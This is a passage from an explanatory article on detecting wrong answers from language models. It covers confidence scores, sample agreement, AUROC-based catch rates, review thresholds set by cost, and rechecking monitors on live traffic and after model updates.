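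The single-pass score fails to flag 15 of the 22 missed errors, so the system never samples those questions. The score correctly flags the other seven, but sampling then clears them, probably because the model repeats the same error in every sample. Agreement among samples is a poor reason to overrule a strong warning, so it would be safer to clear only mild warnings this way and send strong ones to a person or a second model. When a question has several right answers, the samples may also disagree and leave a false flag in place.

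These catch rates are optimistic for the scores that take the least compute. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 70% of errors with a 20% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.83. In OpenHalDet, the average token log-probability had an AUROC closer to 0.70. With that AUROC and the same false-alarm rate, it would catch only about 46% of the errors, or 23 of the 50. About 18 of those would still be flagged after sampling.

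### Setting the threshold

A threshold should depend on what errors and reviews cost. If a score gives a calibrated probability that an answer is wrong, and reviewers always recognise an error, it pays to review an answer when

probability of error > cost of a review / cost of a missed error

If a review costs $3 and a missed error costs $30, the threshold for review is a 10% chance of error. If the score isn't calibrated, the operator can instead decide how many answers to review based on the reviewers' capacity. A team that can check 100 of every 1,000 answers should check the 100 with the lowest confidence. This only requires the score to rank answers well. If the score is agreement among a few samples, stated confidence can break ties.

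To set the threshold, the operator needs graded answers to the kind of questions its own users ask. Xiong, Guo and colleagues used 500 questions from each dataset and chose the cut-off that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a point of the best. For GPT-OSS-20B, the cut-offs ranged from 0.20 on mathematics to 0.80 on a broad set of exam questions, even though the same network produced the scores. Some of that range may reflect how much extra samples help on each dataset, but copying a threshold from one task to another is still clearly risky.

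The number of errors in the graded set matters more than its size. A set of 500 answers with a 5% error rate contains only about 25 errors. A measured catch rate of 70% then has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. The operator can add questions known to be difficult to get more errors, but must then adjust the results to match the mix of questions in real traffic.

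The share of wrong answers also affects how useful the flags are. If 200 of every 1,000 answers were wrong instead of 50, the same single-pass score would flag 140 wrong answers and 160 right ones, so 47% of the flagged answers would be wrong instead of 16%. A monitor that is precise on a hard benchmark can therefore produce mostly false alarms when most live questions are easy.

### Testing on live traffic and after updates

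It is sensible at first to record a new monitor's scores without holding back any answers. People can then grade a sample of the answers, including some the monitor would have passed. If they grade only the flagged answers, they learn how many flags were false but not how many errors the monitor missed.

Missed errors are rare, so estimating their number accurately requires grading many answers. In the two-stage example, a random 200 of the 915 passed answers would contain about five errors, which scales up to an estimate near 22 with a standard error of about 10. Grading more answers just below the flagging threshold should find more errors for the same effort, but the estimate then has to weight each graded answer by the number of similar answers it represents. The sample should still include a few highly confident answers, because errors that the model repeats with confidence may not appear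 near the threshold.

A model update can invalidate both the score and its threshold. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on gradient scores from three models and tested it on a fourth. Average AUROCs were between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing. Updating a model within its family is a smaller change than switching families, but a probe can still fail because the new model's hidden states may represent the same information differently. A probe on a separate reader model should be less affected, since the reader stays the same when the answering model changes.

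To recheck the monitor, the operator can run a fixed set of prompts through the new model and grade the new answers, since the old grades don't apply to them. The catch rate may fall because a better model no longer makes the unstable errors that were easiest to catch. The operator should repeat the test after changing the prompt, the temperature or the reasoning budget.

It also helps to track the share of flagged answers, because some changes happen without notice. If a monitor normally flags 22.5% of answers, the share in a batch of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a jump to 28%. Rerunning the fixed prompts can help find the cause. If their scores have also moved, the model or its settings have probably changed. If not, users are probably asking different questions.
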